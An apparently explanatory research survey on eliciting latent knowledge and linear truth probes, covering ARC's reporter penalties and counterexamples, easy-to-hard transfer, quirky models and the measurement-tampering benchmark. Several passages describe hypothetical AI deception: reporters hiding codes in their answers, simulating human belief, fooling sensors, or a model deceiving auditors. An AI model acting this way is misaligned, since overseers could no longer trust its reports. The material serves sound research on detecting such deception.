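**Answers that vary with the hidden state.** If two scenes produce the same video but the diamond is safe in only one, the human simulator gives the same answer for both, while the direct translator gives different answers. Several entrants therefore proposed rewarding reporters whose answers are hard to predict or sensitive to the predictor's state. But a reporter can earn that reward without answering truthfully, by using the state as a source of random numbers to choose among the explanations that a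 person would find consistent with the video.

**Usefulness to another AI.** Another proposal is to reward the reporter for answers that help a second model with some task, usually guessing the predictor's activations, since random answers wouldn't help. But the reporter can hide a code in its wording, or in its answers to questions that people can't check. Some entrants tried to prevent this by restricting the reporter to a few possible answers and requiring them to be consistent. ARC replied that the reporter could still put its code in details that the video leaves open, such as events on the far side of the moon. Excluding irrelevant questions would remove that example, but the video also leaves open relevant details, such as whether someone has tampered with the camera. This counterexample assumes that computing such a code takes little computation. ARC considered that a substantial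 extra assumption, and awarded prizes to proposals whose counterexamples needed it.

A **continuity** penalty penalizes a probe whose answers change abruptly when the activations change only slightly. Suppose a thief puts up a fake screen in 1 second, then in 0.5 seconds, then in 0.25, until it goes up between two frames of the video. The direct translator's answers barely change from one attempt to the next, while the human simulator's answer flips at the first attempt the camera misses. The penalty would catch this flip if similar scenes have similar activations, but they may not. For example, a predictor could represent the world as a list of sentences, in which inserting the word "not" changes the activations slightly but the meaning greatly.

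**Reading few activations.** Entrants also proposed limiting which activations the reporter can use, in the hope that it could read about the diamond but not reconstruct the video. If the reporter chooses what to read as it goes, it can stop once it has determined what people will believe, as with the rigged camera. If the designer fixes the choice in advance, an honest reporter may fail because the predictor stores the same fact in different places on different occasions. Giving many reporters random subsets also fails if human simulation needs far fewer activations than direct translation, because nearly every subset large enough for translation is then large enough for simulation.

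**Compressing the predictor's state.** In this proposal, another model condenses the predictor's state into a summary that is sufficient to answer many questions but not to reconstruct the video. But an extremely efficient summary is a description of what a person would believe, since it leaves out everything that means nothing to people. It is unclear whether any model could compute such a summary in a reasonable time. ARC thought this proposal made a bad reporter's job harder, and expected the best practical summary to mix direct translation with human simulation.

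**Causal interventions.** The proposal is to find the smallest change to the predictor's state that changes one of the reporter's answers, rerun the later part of the computation, and ask people whether the reporter's other answers are still plausible. If the reporter is honest, a change that makes the diamond disappear should also change its answers about what happens next. The counterexample is a reporter that uses one part of the state as a message channel. It normally simulates a human looking at the video, but when someone has altered that part, it decodes the alteration as a hypothetical, such as "suppose the diamond is gone", and simulates a human reasoning about that. The search selects this alteration because it is so small.

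Another group of entrants proposed training a series of reporters for gradually more powerful predictors, and penalising the difference between each reporter and the next. The first predictor might be simple enough that training would favour direct translation, and later reporters would then need only small updates. ARC compares this to a common hope among machine learning researchers that systems which are honest early in training will stay honest. But a predictor may develop a new way of making predictions. Even if the predictor relies on the new method only slightly at first, an honest reporter needs a whole new translation for that method, and adding a human simulator may incur a smaller penalty.

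### What the counterexamples establish

Each counterexample shows that a penalty can fail under certain assumptions about the predictor. Most require the direct translator to be larger or slower than the human simulator, by as much as necessary. None is evidence that existing models meet these assumptions. ARC acknowledged in its contest rules that such situations "may or may not come up in practice".

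Christiano himself later described cases where the counterexamples probably wouldn't arise. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) proposes a small grid world in which a robot pushes rocks and a diamond around, two cameras report colours, and a pressure plate reports weight. After 200 steps, a robber wakes up and tries to take the diamond. Christiano saw very little reason to expect a human simulator to be easier to learn here than a direct translator, so simply training a classifier to tell whether the diamond is safe or the sensors have been tampered with should work.

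A method may also fail at a smaller size on the tidy predictors in the test cases than on real ones. In a deliberately crude example from Christiano and colleagues, a method that fails on a Bayes net with more than 10⁹ parameters might still work on a realistic AI with up to 10¹². The Alignment Research Center has also warned that worst-case work may miss strategies that exploit important structure in real models.

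The intuitions in favour of the penalties are also untested, and the theory gives no estimate of how much any of them would help. Christiano and colleagues advised against relying on a single penalty. If they had a powerful AI and little time to prepare, they would train many reporters with different data and different combinations of penalties, and treat a plan as dangerous if any of the reporters reported tampering. They reasoned that a reporter that fails will probably give the answer a person would have given, so an alarming answer that no person would have given deserves attention even if only one reporter gives it. This reasoning doesn't hold if training rewards any of the reporters for being alarming or simply for being different. They also expected the whole approach to fail for large enough models that do their own learning or planning internally.

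At the end of 2021 they were fairly optimistic about the theory. Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution was possible, and a 25% chance of progress within a year that would qualitatively change their picture of the problem. They had first thought the hard part would be finding any loss function that prefers the direct translator, but after working through these penalties they were no longer sure there was a fundamental difficulty.

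### ARC's later work

ARC moved on from these penalties fairly quickly. Christiano's November 2022 post describes a different approach called mechanistic anomaly detection. It uses training scenes in which the diamond looks safe because it is safe, seeks an explanation of how the predictor's computation produces that appearance, and checks whether the same explanation applies to a new scene. If a thief has replaced the diamond with a perfect copy, the video looks right for a different reason. In its 2021 report, ARC had already said it was most excited about a related idea, examining the "reasons" why a reporter's answers are consistent.

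*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* tests detectors of this general kind on models trained to behave differently in different contexts. The detectors distinguish normal from anomalous behaviour well on some tasks but not all.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) stated in *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* (2024) that it was no longer pursuing most of the approaches in the 2021 report. A researcher there writes in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) that anomaly detection is now also "mostly on the back burner", and that nobody has managed to turn the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. ARC now works mainly on estimating how a network will behave by analysing its weights instead of sampling its outputs. It hopes to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure this way, and then train the model to reduce that probability.

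Christiano returned as ARC's executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes human researchers obsolete. This is an estimate of whether ARC can find explanations for neural networks' behaviour in time. His earlier 50% was an estimate of whether a worst-case solution exists at all, so the 10% is not an update of it.

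### Applying the penalties to a linear probe

The reporters in these arguments can be large neural networks that carry out long computations. A linear probe computes a single weighted sum, so it can't run a model of human reasoning. It can act as a human simulator only if the language model has already computed what people believe and stored it in its activations. Christiano and colleagues discuss reporters that reuse the predictor's knowledge of people in this way, but they concentrate on reporters that model people on their own, which they consider the harder problem.

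This changes which penalties are useful. For a probe that reads one layer, they become:

| What the penalty targets | Form for a linear probe |
|---|---|
| Complexity | Sum of squared weights |
| Computation time | The same for every probe that reads the whole vector, so it has no effect |
| Late variables | A charge for each layer the model runs before the probe |
| Working with many predictors | A search for alternative language models that suit the probe, which would be very expensive |
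| Inconsistency across inputs | Differences between scores that ought to be related |
| Too little variation | A reward for the variance of scores on unlabelled questions |
| Abrupt changes | Sum of squared weights again |
| Reading many activations | Number of weights that are not zero |
| Implausible causal effects | Shift the activations along w, run the remaining layers, and check the other answers |

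Usefulness to another AI and compression are also possible, but they require training further models alongside the probe.

The penalty on abrupt changes adds nothing new because a linear probe is already continuous. If two activation vectors x and x′ are close, their scores z and z′ must be close as well:

|z − z′| ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖x − x′‖

The only way to tighten this limit for all inputs is to make the weights smaller, which ordinary L2 regularisation already does.

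A reward for variation in the score is easy to compute, but it doesn't solve the problem in the two-feature example, where the score is a·t + b·h, t is truth and h is human belief. If half the statements in the hard set are true and people believe half of the set, t and h have the same variance, so swapping a and b doesn't change the variance of the score. The direct translator, with (a, b) = (4, 0), and the human simulator, with (0, 4), therefore earn the same reward.

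Neither the 2021 report nor ARC's account of the prize includes any experiments. Other researchers have tried at least two of the penalties on linear probes. Weight penalties are routine, and CCS applies a simple check across inputs, requiring the probabilities of a statement and its negation to sum to one. ARC's contest rules favoured penalties on a reporter's internal structure over penalties on its answers, because ARC expected that a bad reporter could satisfy the latter. But a linear probe has hardly any internal structure to penalise beyond its weights and its layer, so most of the other available penalties are on its answers.

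A penalty on later layers would also be simple to add, but Poulis and colleagues' results are evidence against it. In their experiment, a strong penalty could have selected one of the early-layer probes that ranked negated statements the wrong way round.

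## How transfer to unanswerable questions is tested, and how well plain probes do

In real use, nobody has the answers to the hard questions, so nobody can grade a probe on them. Researchers therefore test transfer on questions whose answers they know, and use those answers only to grade the probe.

### Keeping the answers hidden

Mallen and colleagues relate their experiments to "sandwiching", which Bowman and colleagues developed in 2022. In sandwiching, the model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than a second group, the experts. The method being tested may use labels only from the less capable group, and the experts then grade the result. A good grade means that the method got answers from the model that the less capable group could not have supplied. In a probe experiment, the labels on the easy set correspond to the less capable group's labels, and the hidden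 labels on the hard set correspond to the experts' judgments.

Hidden labels can influence a probe without entering the loss. If an experimenter chooses a layer, a penalty strength or which methods to report by their scores on the hard set, those scores will be too high. CCS finds a direction but not which end of it means "true", so the experimenter must choose that too. Mallen and colleagues make these choices with easy questions only, except in one experiment described below. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, tuned their training settings without the hidden labels but used those labels to decide which techniques to present in the main text.

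A transfer experiment is also more informative if it compares the probe with a label-free method and with a probe trained on the hidden labels, which shows how well a probe can do when it has those labels. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), for example, detectors trained on labels from related datasets had an AUROC of 0.657, compared with 0.728 for detectors trained on labels from the target data and 0.773 for a score that uses no labels.

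### Three meanings of "hard"

A question can be hard for people, meaning they label it wrongly or only at great cost, or hard for the model, meaning the model tends to get it wrong. It can also have no definite answer, for instance because it is ambiguous.

How hard a question is for language models often doesn't match human measures of its difficulty. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) compared difficulty for models with human measures such as school grade and number of reasoning steps. Most correlations were close to zero. The highest was 0.56, for answer length in one set of maths problems, but the correlation with answer length was −0.28 in a set of exam questions from many subjects. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) compared several human measures and found that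 they are also inconsistent with each other.

A probe is most useful on questions that are hard for people but not for the model, since the model's activations may contain an answer that people lack. If the answer isn't encoded there, the probe can't recover it.

Questions with no definite answer can't test transfer, because there is no correct label to grade against, but some datasets include them anyway. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026) tested probes on PopQA, a set of questions about obscure people and things. Many of the names are ambiguous, so the models often asked for clarification, which the automatic grading counted as a wrong answer. A probe's score on PopQA therefore depends partly on how it treats these requests.

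| Test | What makes a question hard | Hard for whom |
|---|---|---|
| Hase and colleagues | School grade, expert rating, skill required, length, number of steps | Mostly people |
| Kordi and colleagues | Thousands of models tend to get it wrong | Models |
| Mallen and colleagues | Large numbers, small cities, little-read books, or high loss in other models | Mostly models |
| Bhandari and colleagues | Obscure subject | The model |
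| Roger and colleagues | Actions that can fool the sensors | People, by assumption |

None of these tests uses questions that people truly can't answer. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to cases such as unsolved scientific questions.

### Training on easy questions and testing on hard ones

Hase and colleagues asked how much is lost by training only on easy questions. They used four datasets, ranging from primary-school science to college-level science and maths, and mainly tested Llama-2-70B. They compared three versions of the model on the same hard questions: one trained on easy questions, one trained on hard questions, and one with no training examples. Their measure is the share of the benefit of hard training that easy training provides:

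supervision gap recovered = (easy − none) / (hard − none)

If accuracy is 50% with no examples, 60% with hard ones and 58% with easy ones, the share is 8/10, or 80%.

In the main experiments, "training" meant putting eight or ten solved examples in the prompt. The share recovered was between 70% and 100% on all six human measures of difficulty. Hase and colleagues report that this also holds with other training methods, including linear probes. For the probes, they ran the model on a question followed by each possible answer and picked the answer whose final activation vector scored highest. They trained each probe on 160 questions.

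They also used probes to show that easy questions can be better training data than hard ones. Assuming people mislabel hard questions twice as often as easy ones, probes trained on easy questions were more accurate on hard college science questions once the error rates reached 10% for easy questions and 20% for hard ones.

The benefit shrank as the difficulty gap grew. On college science questions, the share recovered was 74% with examples from eighth-grade science and 57% with third-grade examples. Hase and colleagues also could not rule out that the models had seen the test questions during their original training, in which case some of the apparent transfer would be memorization.

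Kordi and colleagues reached a less hopeful conclusion. They estimated difficulty with Item Response Theory, a method from educational testing, treating language models as the students. Each model j has an ability θ_j and each question i a difficulty β_i, and the probability of a correct answer is

P(correct) = σ(θ_j − β_i)

where σ is the sigmoid function that a linear probe uses. A model whose ability equals the difficulty is right half the time, and one whose ability is 2 points higher is right 88% of the time. Fitting this formula to public results from more than 4,000 models per dataset gave a difficulty for every question in six datasets. Kordi and colleagues then sorted each dataset into ten equal bins, fine-tuned models on one bin at a time, and tested them on the others.

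Models improved most on bins close to the one they had trained on. After training on the easiest bin of MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions, Qwen2.5-14B did well on the neighbouring bins but got rapidly worse from the middle of the range upwards. When the training and test bins were far enough apart, accuracy could fall below that of the same model with no extra training. Training on the hardest questions didn't reliably help with easy ones either.

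The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. How hard a question is for people is nearly unrelated to how hard it is for models, so the questions that Hase and colleagues classed as hard may have included many that are easy for models. The studies also use different baselines. If training on hard questions raises accuracy from 60% to 62%, and training on easy ones raises it to 61.6%, the easy questions recover 80% of the gap. But the gain is only 1.6 percentage points, which would look like almost no transfer in Kordi and colleagues' results. Kordi and colleagues also updated all of a model's weights, which can damage abilities it already had. Training a probe leaves the model unchanged, so their results are only indirect evidence about probes.

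*Easy2Hard-Bench* (2024) also used Item Response Theory and also found that transfer was best between similar levels of difficulty. Its difficulty ratings mostly agree with human judgement, unlike those of Kordi and colleagues. The agreement is partly by design, since Kordi and colleagues say the ratings came from a subset of models selected to match human rankings.

### Plain probes on unfamiliar questions

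Bhandari and colleagues trained probes on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and tested them without retraining on PopQA and on HaluEval, another set of factual questions. They had each model generate its own answers, added the word "True" or "False" after each one, and trained the probe to detect whether that word correctly labeled the answer. The table gives AUROCs for two linear probes and a small neural network.

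| Model and test set | Logistic regression | Difference in means | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, HaluEval | 0.667 | 0.616 | 0.745 |
| Gemma-2-2B, PopQA | not significant | not significant | 0.653 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, HaluEval | 0.633 | 0.597 | 0.710 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, PopQA | 0.649 | 0.589 | 0.678 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, HaluEval | 0.612 | 0.671 | 0.678 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, PopQA | 0.591 | 0.672 | 0.573 |

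These scores are weak, but not always because of poor transfer. Logistic regression on Llama-3.2-3B had an AUROC of only 0.625 on held-out TriviaQA questions, and it did no worse on the other datasets. The design is also hard for a linear probe because the label depends on whether the added word matches the correctness of the answer. A linear probe only computes a weighted sum, so it can't detect this match unless the model has already computed it. This may explain why the neural network did better here, although other studies have found little advantage in more complex probes.

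A question can also be harder because it takes more reasoning steps. Poulis and colleagues tested a probe on a task with more steps than the one it was trained on. Its AUROC was 0.57, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on the longer task.

### The quirky models

In most of these tests, the model answers as accurately as it can, so a probe that only predicts the model's answer can score nearly as well as one that tracks the truth. Mallen and colleagues built their "quirky" models to separate these two kinds of probe. The models answer correctly for "Alice" and make systematic errors for "Bob".

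They wrote 12 datasets of two-choice questions, each with its own measure of difficulty and its own error for Bob:

| Dataset | Question | Harder when | Bob's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | Is this city the capital of its region? | The city is smaller | Is it the region's largest city? |
| Hemisphere | Is this city in the Northern Hemisphere? | The city is smaller | Is it east of Greenwich? |
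| Population | Does this city have over 30,000 people? | The city is smaller | Is it in one of the ten most populous countries? |
| Authors | Did this person write this book? | The book has fewer online ratings | Is the first name right? |
| SciQ | Is this the answer to a science question? | Other models have a higher loss | Does it appear in the accompanying passage? |
| Sentiment | Is this review positive? | Other models have a higher loss | Does it contain a word from a list of positive words? |
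| NLI | Does one sentence imply or contradict another? | Other models have a higher loss | Does the second sentence contain a negation? |
| Addition, subtraction, multiplication, modular addition | Is this result right? | The smaller number is larger | Is the first digit one too high? |
| Squaring | Is this result right? | The number is larger | Is the first digit one too high? |

For the sum 37 + 15, a quirky model accepts 52 when the prompt names Alice and 62 when it names Bob. Bob's errors come from rules that a person could plausibly follow, rather than being random or the opposite of the correct answer, so Alice and Bob agree on some questions.

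Mallen and colleagues made 96 quirky models by fine-tuning each of eight base models, ranging from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each dataset separately. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights without changing the original ones. Every quirky model answers for both Alice and Bob.

They call the least difficult quarter of a dataset "easy" and the most difficult quarter "hard". In the main test, they train probes on easy questions in Alice's contexts and apply them to hard questions in Bob's contexts. The test questions are harder than any the probe has seen, and the model's output no longer follows the truth. The output and the truth coincide throughout the training data, so the probe could have learned to follow either.

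### Performance gap recovered

AUROCs are hard to compare across datasets if even a good probe does poorly on some of them. Mallen and colleagues therefore place each probe between a floor and a ceiling:

performance gap recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

All three quantities are AUROCs for the correct answer on hard questions. The floor comes from a probe trained to predict Bob's answers in Bob's contexts, and the ceiling from a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's contexts. A value of 0 means the probe identifies correct answers no better than Bob does, and a value of 1 means it does as well as the ceiling probe.

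On average, the floor is 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87. The best method, logistic regression on contrast pairs, has an AUROC of 0.79, so it recovers

(0.79 − 0.53) / (0.87 − 0.53) = 0.26 / 0.34 = 0.76

The published value is 0.75, a difference small enough to come from rounding the AUROCs.

The measure is unreliable when the floor and the ceiling are close, because the denominator is then nearly zero. On the authors dataset both are 0.64, and CCS scores −14.59, which means very little. To limit this problem, Mallen and colleagues average the AUROCs over datasets before calculating the overall figure.

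### How much the probes recovered

The second column below gives the results of the main test. The third gives the results of training the probes on Alice's questions and testing them on Bob's, with questions of every difficulty in both. CRC is another method that fits a probe to contrast pairs without labels. It uses the direction along which the differences between the paired activations vary most.

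| Method | Alice's easy to Bob's hard | Alice to Bob, all difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Difference in means on contrast pairs | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Difference in means | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| CCS | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| CRC | 0.54 | 0.66 |

Plain supervised probes recovered more than two-thirds of the gap, even though their training data included no hard questions and none of Bob's errors. Using contrast pairs added a few points. CCS recovered 0.21 less than logistic regression on contrast pairs, although both use the same activations.

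Training only on easy questions lowered the score by 0.13 for logistic regression and 0.07 for difference in means. The 0.07 drop may be smaller because the difference-in-means direction has more influence on the model's own answers.

When Mallen and colleagues trained logistic regression on correct labels in Bob's contexts, it recovered 0.984. The model's activations still represented the right answer almost as clearly as they did for Alice, but the probes trained on Alice's easy questions did not fully find it. Better training could therefore in principle close most of the remaining gap, as a regularisation term would have to do.

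The averages cover datasets with very different results. Logistic regression on contrast pairs recovered 0.92 on hemisphere and sentiment, but 0.49 on subtraction and 0.40 on SciQ. Larger and more capable base models gave better results.

The unsupervised methods were very sensitive to wording. Mallen and colleagues repeated the test on Mistral 7B with a mixture of at least ten differently worded templates for each dataset. Logistic regression rose from 0.63 to 0.70, and its contrast-pair version fell from 0.87 to 0.83. The unsupervised methods fell much further, CCS from 0.67 to −0.01 and CRC from 0.59 to 0.06. Putting the varied text inside a standard frame, which ended by asking whether the statement was factually correct, raised CCS to 0.52 and CRC to 0.64.

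### Fitting CCS to all the questions

Label-free methods are attractive mainly because they can train on the hard questions themselves. Mallen and colleagues tested this by fitting CCS and CRC to all the examples, including Bob's hard ones. Both did much worse. CCS fell from 0.54 to 0.15, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.58, and CRC fell from 0.54 to 0.36.

Even these scores are slightly inflated. In this experiment alone, Mallen and colleagues used the correct answers to decide which end of the probe's direction means "true", and a real user would not have them. They conclude that CCS and CRC gain nothing directly from being unsupervised.

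### Predicting transfer from the easy set

CCS and CRC did have one advantage, which was that their scores on held-out easy questions better indicated how they would do on the hard set. This helps a user who can't grade a probe on the hard set. Mallen and colleagues tested it by comparing the two scores for probes from every model and layer.

For CCS and CRC, a probe's score on Alice's easy questions was strongly correlated with its score on Bob's hard ones. The first score predicted the second much less reliably for supervised probes, many of which were highly accurate on easy questions but failed in Bob's contexts.

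The failures came mostly from later layers, where supervised probes sometimes tracked the model's output instead of the truth. This doesn't affect the score on the easy set. CCS and CRC rarely tracked the output, so their errors were mostly of a kind that also appears on easy questions.

This predictability has limited value on its own, because a user would have to choose between probes that are usually more accurate but can fail without warning and probes that are less accurate but fail more visibly. Mallen and colleagues suggest combining the two by finding a supervised method that, like CCS and CRC, tends to ignore who is named in the prompt. VINC-S, a later training objective that adds consistency terms to the label loss, is one attempt to do this.

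The correlation also holds only across the probes in this experiment. CCS collapsed when the wording varied, which shows that changing the prompts can matter more than whether training is supervised.

### The measurement-tampering benchmark

Roger and colleagues built a test closer to the SmartVault. In their main dataset, each example is a short Python program in which a robber and a protector act on a vault that initially holds a diamond. Three sensors then check how shiny the contents are, how hard they are, and whether the vault's printed description includes the word "Diamond". A program can fool the sensors, for example by replacing the diamond with a hard rock and overwriting the code that measures shine.

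The trusted programs use 29 kinds of action that never make the sensors report a missing diamond as present. The untrusted programs can also use 76 other kinds, some of which do. A detector gets the sensor readings for all the programs, but no labels showing which untrusted readings are false. Its score is the AUROC for ranking programs where the diamond is present above programs where all three sensors falsely report it as present.

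The model, a 350-million-parameter code model, learns only to predict the sensor readings, not to state where the diamond is. This makes the test harder in one respect than the test on the quirky models, which learned to give Alice the correct answers.

The two best techniques reached AUROCs of 0.93 and 0.91 on this dataset. Both went beyond plain training on trusted examples by using the unlabelled untrusted programs. They did less well on the other three datasets:

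- In stories about an AI that has to earn a certain profit and may deceive its auditors, the best technique beat the simple baselines but was far from perfect. Probes trained only on the trusted stories scored well below 0.5, so they tended to rank successful deceptions above real profits.
- In a dataset about rules for editing text, one technique was notably better than the baselines but well short of a probe trained on the true labels.
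- In a dataset of short programs with test cases, nothing beat the baselines. The model was poor at predicting the test results to begin with.

The techniques worked best on the diamond dataset, which Roger and colleagues consider the least realistic. They warn that a technique could succeed on it by exploiting patterns that more realistic data would not contain.

### How far planted errors resemble real ones

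The quirky models are the most direct test of whether a probe can find the true answer when the model outputs a wrong one, but their errors are artificial in several ways. Most obviously, a name in the prompt signals when to make them. A real model that has learned its annotators' mistakes would make them without a cue like "Bob". *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* found that detectors trained to flag Bob's contexts had partly relied on the names. With 16 names of each kind instead of one, detection was as hard or harder on all but one dataset. This affects truth probes less directly because they don't need to identify Bob, but a fixed name may also make it easier for the model to keep the two sets of answers separate.

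That follow-up also found a flaw in its versions of two datasets. In SciQ, the correct label was "true" for more than 99% of easy questions and "false" for more than 99% of hard ones. The population dataset had a similar reversal, and Mallen and colleagues left it out of their results for the main test because only one label remained. With so few examples of one class, an AUROC is very uncertain, and a low score on SciQ may be due to this imbalance as much as to the difficulty of the questions.

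It is also unclear whether a quirky model represents Bob's answers as wrong. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) discusses models trained to give wrong answers when the prompt contains a trigger. Such a model may represent the answer as false and give it anyway, it may have learned that the trigger changes which answer is right, or it may just be producing a conditioned response. A probe that works on a conditioned response might not work on a model that is trying to mislead someone. Mallen and colleagues' high recovery rates show that their models kept a readable version of the correct answer in Bob's contexts, but they don't show that a model that gives false answers for other reasons would do the same.

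Fine-tuning on a narrow task may make the results look better. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models with planted behaviours and could identify from each model's activations what it had been trained on, even on unrelated text. The traces were strong enough to overwhelm those of ordinary chat training. The paper concludes that such signals are artificially strong and recommends mixing in as much unrelated data as possible during fine-tuning.

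Mallen and colleagues raise a related concern about their own models. Each model learned a single task with two characters, so it had little other knowledge to represent alongside the truth. They think it implausible that a general-purpose model keeps every person's beliefs readable in every context. The fine-tuning data also included Alice's correct answers to hard questions. When nobody knows the answers, a model can't be trained on them and might represent them less clearly.

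Another possibility, which the experiment does not cover, is a deceptive model that always gives whatever answer people will accept. Its answers would match the truth on every question people can check. The quirky models, by contrast, are truthful for Alice because they use their knowledge of the right answer. With the deceptive model, the easy set would still have correct labels, but there would be no truthful context in which to train a probe.

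Smith and colleagues object that there are no trusted examples of serious cases for testing whether probes trained on simple cases still work. They do not claim that the probes will fail. Mallen and colleagues suggest getting closer to serious cases by testing models that have learned errors from ordinary human feedback, with nothing in the prompt to show which labels were unreliable.

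## Limiting the probe itself: weight penalties, class means and choice of layer

The simplest ways to regularise a probe use only the easy set. A designer can penalise large weights, compute the weights from class averages instead of fitting them, choose which layer the probe reads, or let it read only a few features. Each method rules out some of the probes that fit the labels, but not according to whether they track truth, so whether it helps on hard questions depends on how the model encodes truth and the features that coincide with it.

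### From a weight penalty to the difference in means

A very strong L2 penalty turns logistic regression into a difference-in-means probe. To see why, write the total loss as the sum of the cross-entropy losses plus (λ/2)‖w‖², where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights and λ is the strength. Setting the slope of this total to zero gives

λw = Σ(y − p)x

Each example contributes its activation vector to the weights in proportion to the probe's error on it. Now make λ very large. The weights shrink towards zero, the score w·x + b is close to b for every example, and the probe gives all of them nearly the same probability. The penalty doesn't cover b, so training sets that probability to ȳ, the share of training examples that are true. Putting ȳ in place of p gives

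w ≈ (1/λ) Σ(y − ȳ)x

If the n₁ true examples have an average activation vector of μ₁ and the n₀ false ones have an average of μ₀, this sum works out as

w ≈ (1/λ) · n₁n₀/(n₁ + n₀) · (μ₁ − μ₀)

The weights therefore point from the average false example to the average true one. With 200 examples of each kind, the weights are the difference between these averages multiplied by 100/λ. The probabilities are useless because they are all close to 0.5, but the AUROC is unaffected because shrinking all the weights by the same factor doesn't change how the probe ranks examples.

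### Linear discriminant analysis

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) starts from the same gap between class means and rescales it:

w = C⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

C is the covariance matrix, which records how much each activation varies within a class and which activations vary together. Multiplying by its inverse lowers the weight on noisy activations and lets the probe use one activation to cancel the noise in another.

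Suppose the first activation is t + n and the second is n, where t is ±1 for truth and n is ±1 for something irrelevant, such as the topic. The class means differ only in the first activation, so the difference-in-means score is t + n. LDA gives weights very close to (1, −1), which subtract the topic and leave a score of t. But if the second activation is −n on new questions, the subtraction adds the topic a second time, and the LDA score becomes t + 2n.

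| Probe | AUROC on familiar questions | AUROC on the new set |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| LDA | 1 | 0.75 |

LDA gains from relationships between activations in the training data, and loses if those relationships change.

### Which feature a weight penalty selects

The two-feature example, with activation t for truth and h for human belief, shows what a weight penalty does when both features fit the labels. Suppose the model represents belief twice as strongly as truth, so t is ±1 and h is ±2. On the easy set, h = 2t, so a probe with weights (a, b) gives the score (a + 2b)·t. Where people are wrong, h = −2t, so the score is (a − 2b)·t. The three probes below have the same loss on the easy set.

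| Weights (a, b) | Sum of squares | Score for a true statement people believe | Score for a true statement people disbelieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| (0.8, 1.6) | 3.2 | 4 | −2.4 |
| (0, 2) | 4 | 4 | −4 |

The smallest weights that give this score are proportional to (1, 2). The gap between class means, (2, 4), has the same direction, so the strength of the penalty doesn't change the ranking. Where truth and belief disagree, the probe ranks by belief, so its AUROC is 0.

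More generally, if the model represents human belief s times as strongly as truth, the weights are proportional to (1, s) and the probe's score where people are wrong is proportional to 1 − s². The probe therefore follows the truth only if s is below 1. An L2 penalty favours salient features, those that account for much of the variation in the activations. This helps when truth is more salient than anything else that fits the labels. It also helps against accidental patterns in a small training set, because a faint pattern needs a large weight to affect the score.

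Rescaling every activation to the same variance would make t and h equal here and produce a tie. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* does this before fitting logistic regression with λ = 10. But in a real model, a feature can be spread over many activations, so rescaling them one at a time doesn't make all features equally strong.

LDA may give a different probe from the difference in means, because it also accounts for noise. Suppose the class means differ by 4 in the belief activation and by 2 in the truth activation, while the variance within each class is 4 for belief and 0.25 for truth. If the noise in the two activations is independent, the LDA weights are 4/4 = 1 for belief and 2/0.25 = 8 for truth, so the probe depends mostly on truth. If the variances were swapped, it would depend on belief even more heavily than the difference in means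 does.

### Difference in means against logistic regression

Neither method has consistently outperformed the other in experiments. In the main test on the quirky models, logistic regression with a fixed L2 penalty of 10⁻³ and difference in means performed almost equally well, and both did better than LDA.

Difference in means varied less than logistic regression or LDA when Mallen and colleagues changed the wording of the prompts for Mistral 7B. It recovered 0.74 with a single template, 0.74 with mixed templates and 0.78 with mixed text inside a standard frame. Logistic regression ranged from 0.57 to 0.70, and LDA from 0.48 to 0.73. But difference in means was more sensitive than logistic regression to how they had made the models quirky. Its score fell from 0.68 to 0.57 when they updated all of a model's weights instead of using LoRA, while the score for logistic regression fell from 0.68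 to 0.63.

*Probing and Steering* compares the methods on Llama-3.1-8B for three behaviours, using test data of a different kind from the training data. For deception, the best logistic regression probe had an AUROC of 0.722 and the best difference-in-means probe 0.696. For recognising high-stakes conversations, the scores were 0.774 and 0.737. For sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false claim, a difference-in-means probe did best, at 0.879. The choice of tokens could matter more than the method. On deception, logistic regression fell from 0.722 to 0.571 when it used only the last token instead of averaging its scores over all tokens.

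### What Belrose proved about difference in means

Nora Belrose (2023) of the research group EleutherAI proved two results that people sometimes cite in favour of difference in means. Both concern a model whose internal concept may differ from the one in the labels, for instance because the labels contain human misconceptions.

Call a linear predictor admissible if its average loss on the labelled data is lower than that of the best constant guess. The first result is that the weights of every admissible predictor have a positive inner product with μ₁ − μ₀, which means that the two directions are less than 90 degrees apart. The proof is short:

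1. Suppose the inner product is zero or negative. The predictor's average score for true examples is then no higher than its average for false ones.
2. The usual loss functions are convex, so replacing every score in a class with the class average can't raise the expected loss.
3. Moving both class averages to the overall average can't raise it either, since no true example's score goes down and no false example's score goes up.
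4. Every example now has the same score, which is a constant guess. The original predictor was therefore no better than a constant guess, so it wasn't admissible.

Conversely, any direction within 90 degrees of the gap is admissible with a suitable scale and bias. This includes half of all directions in activation space, so admissibility is a very weak condition.

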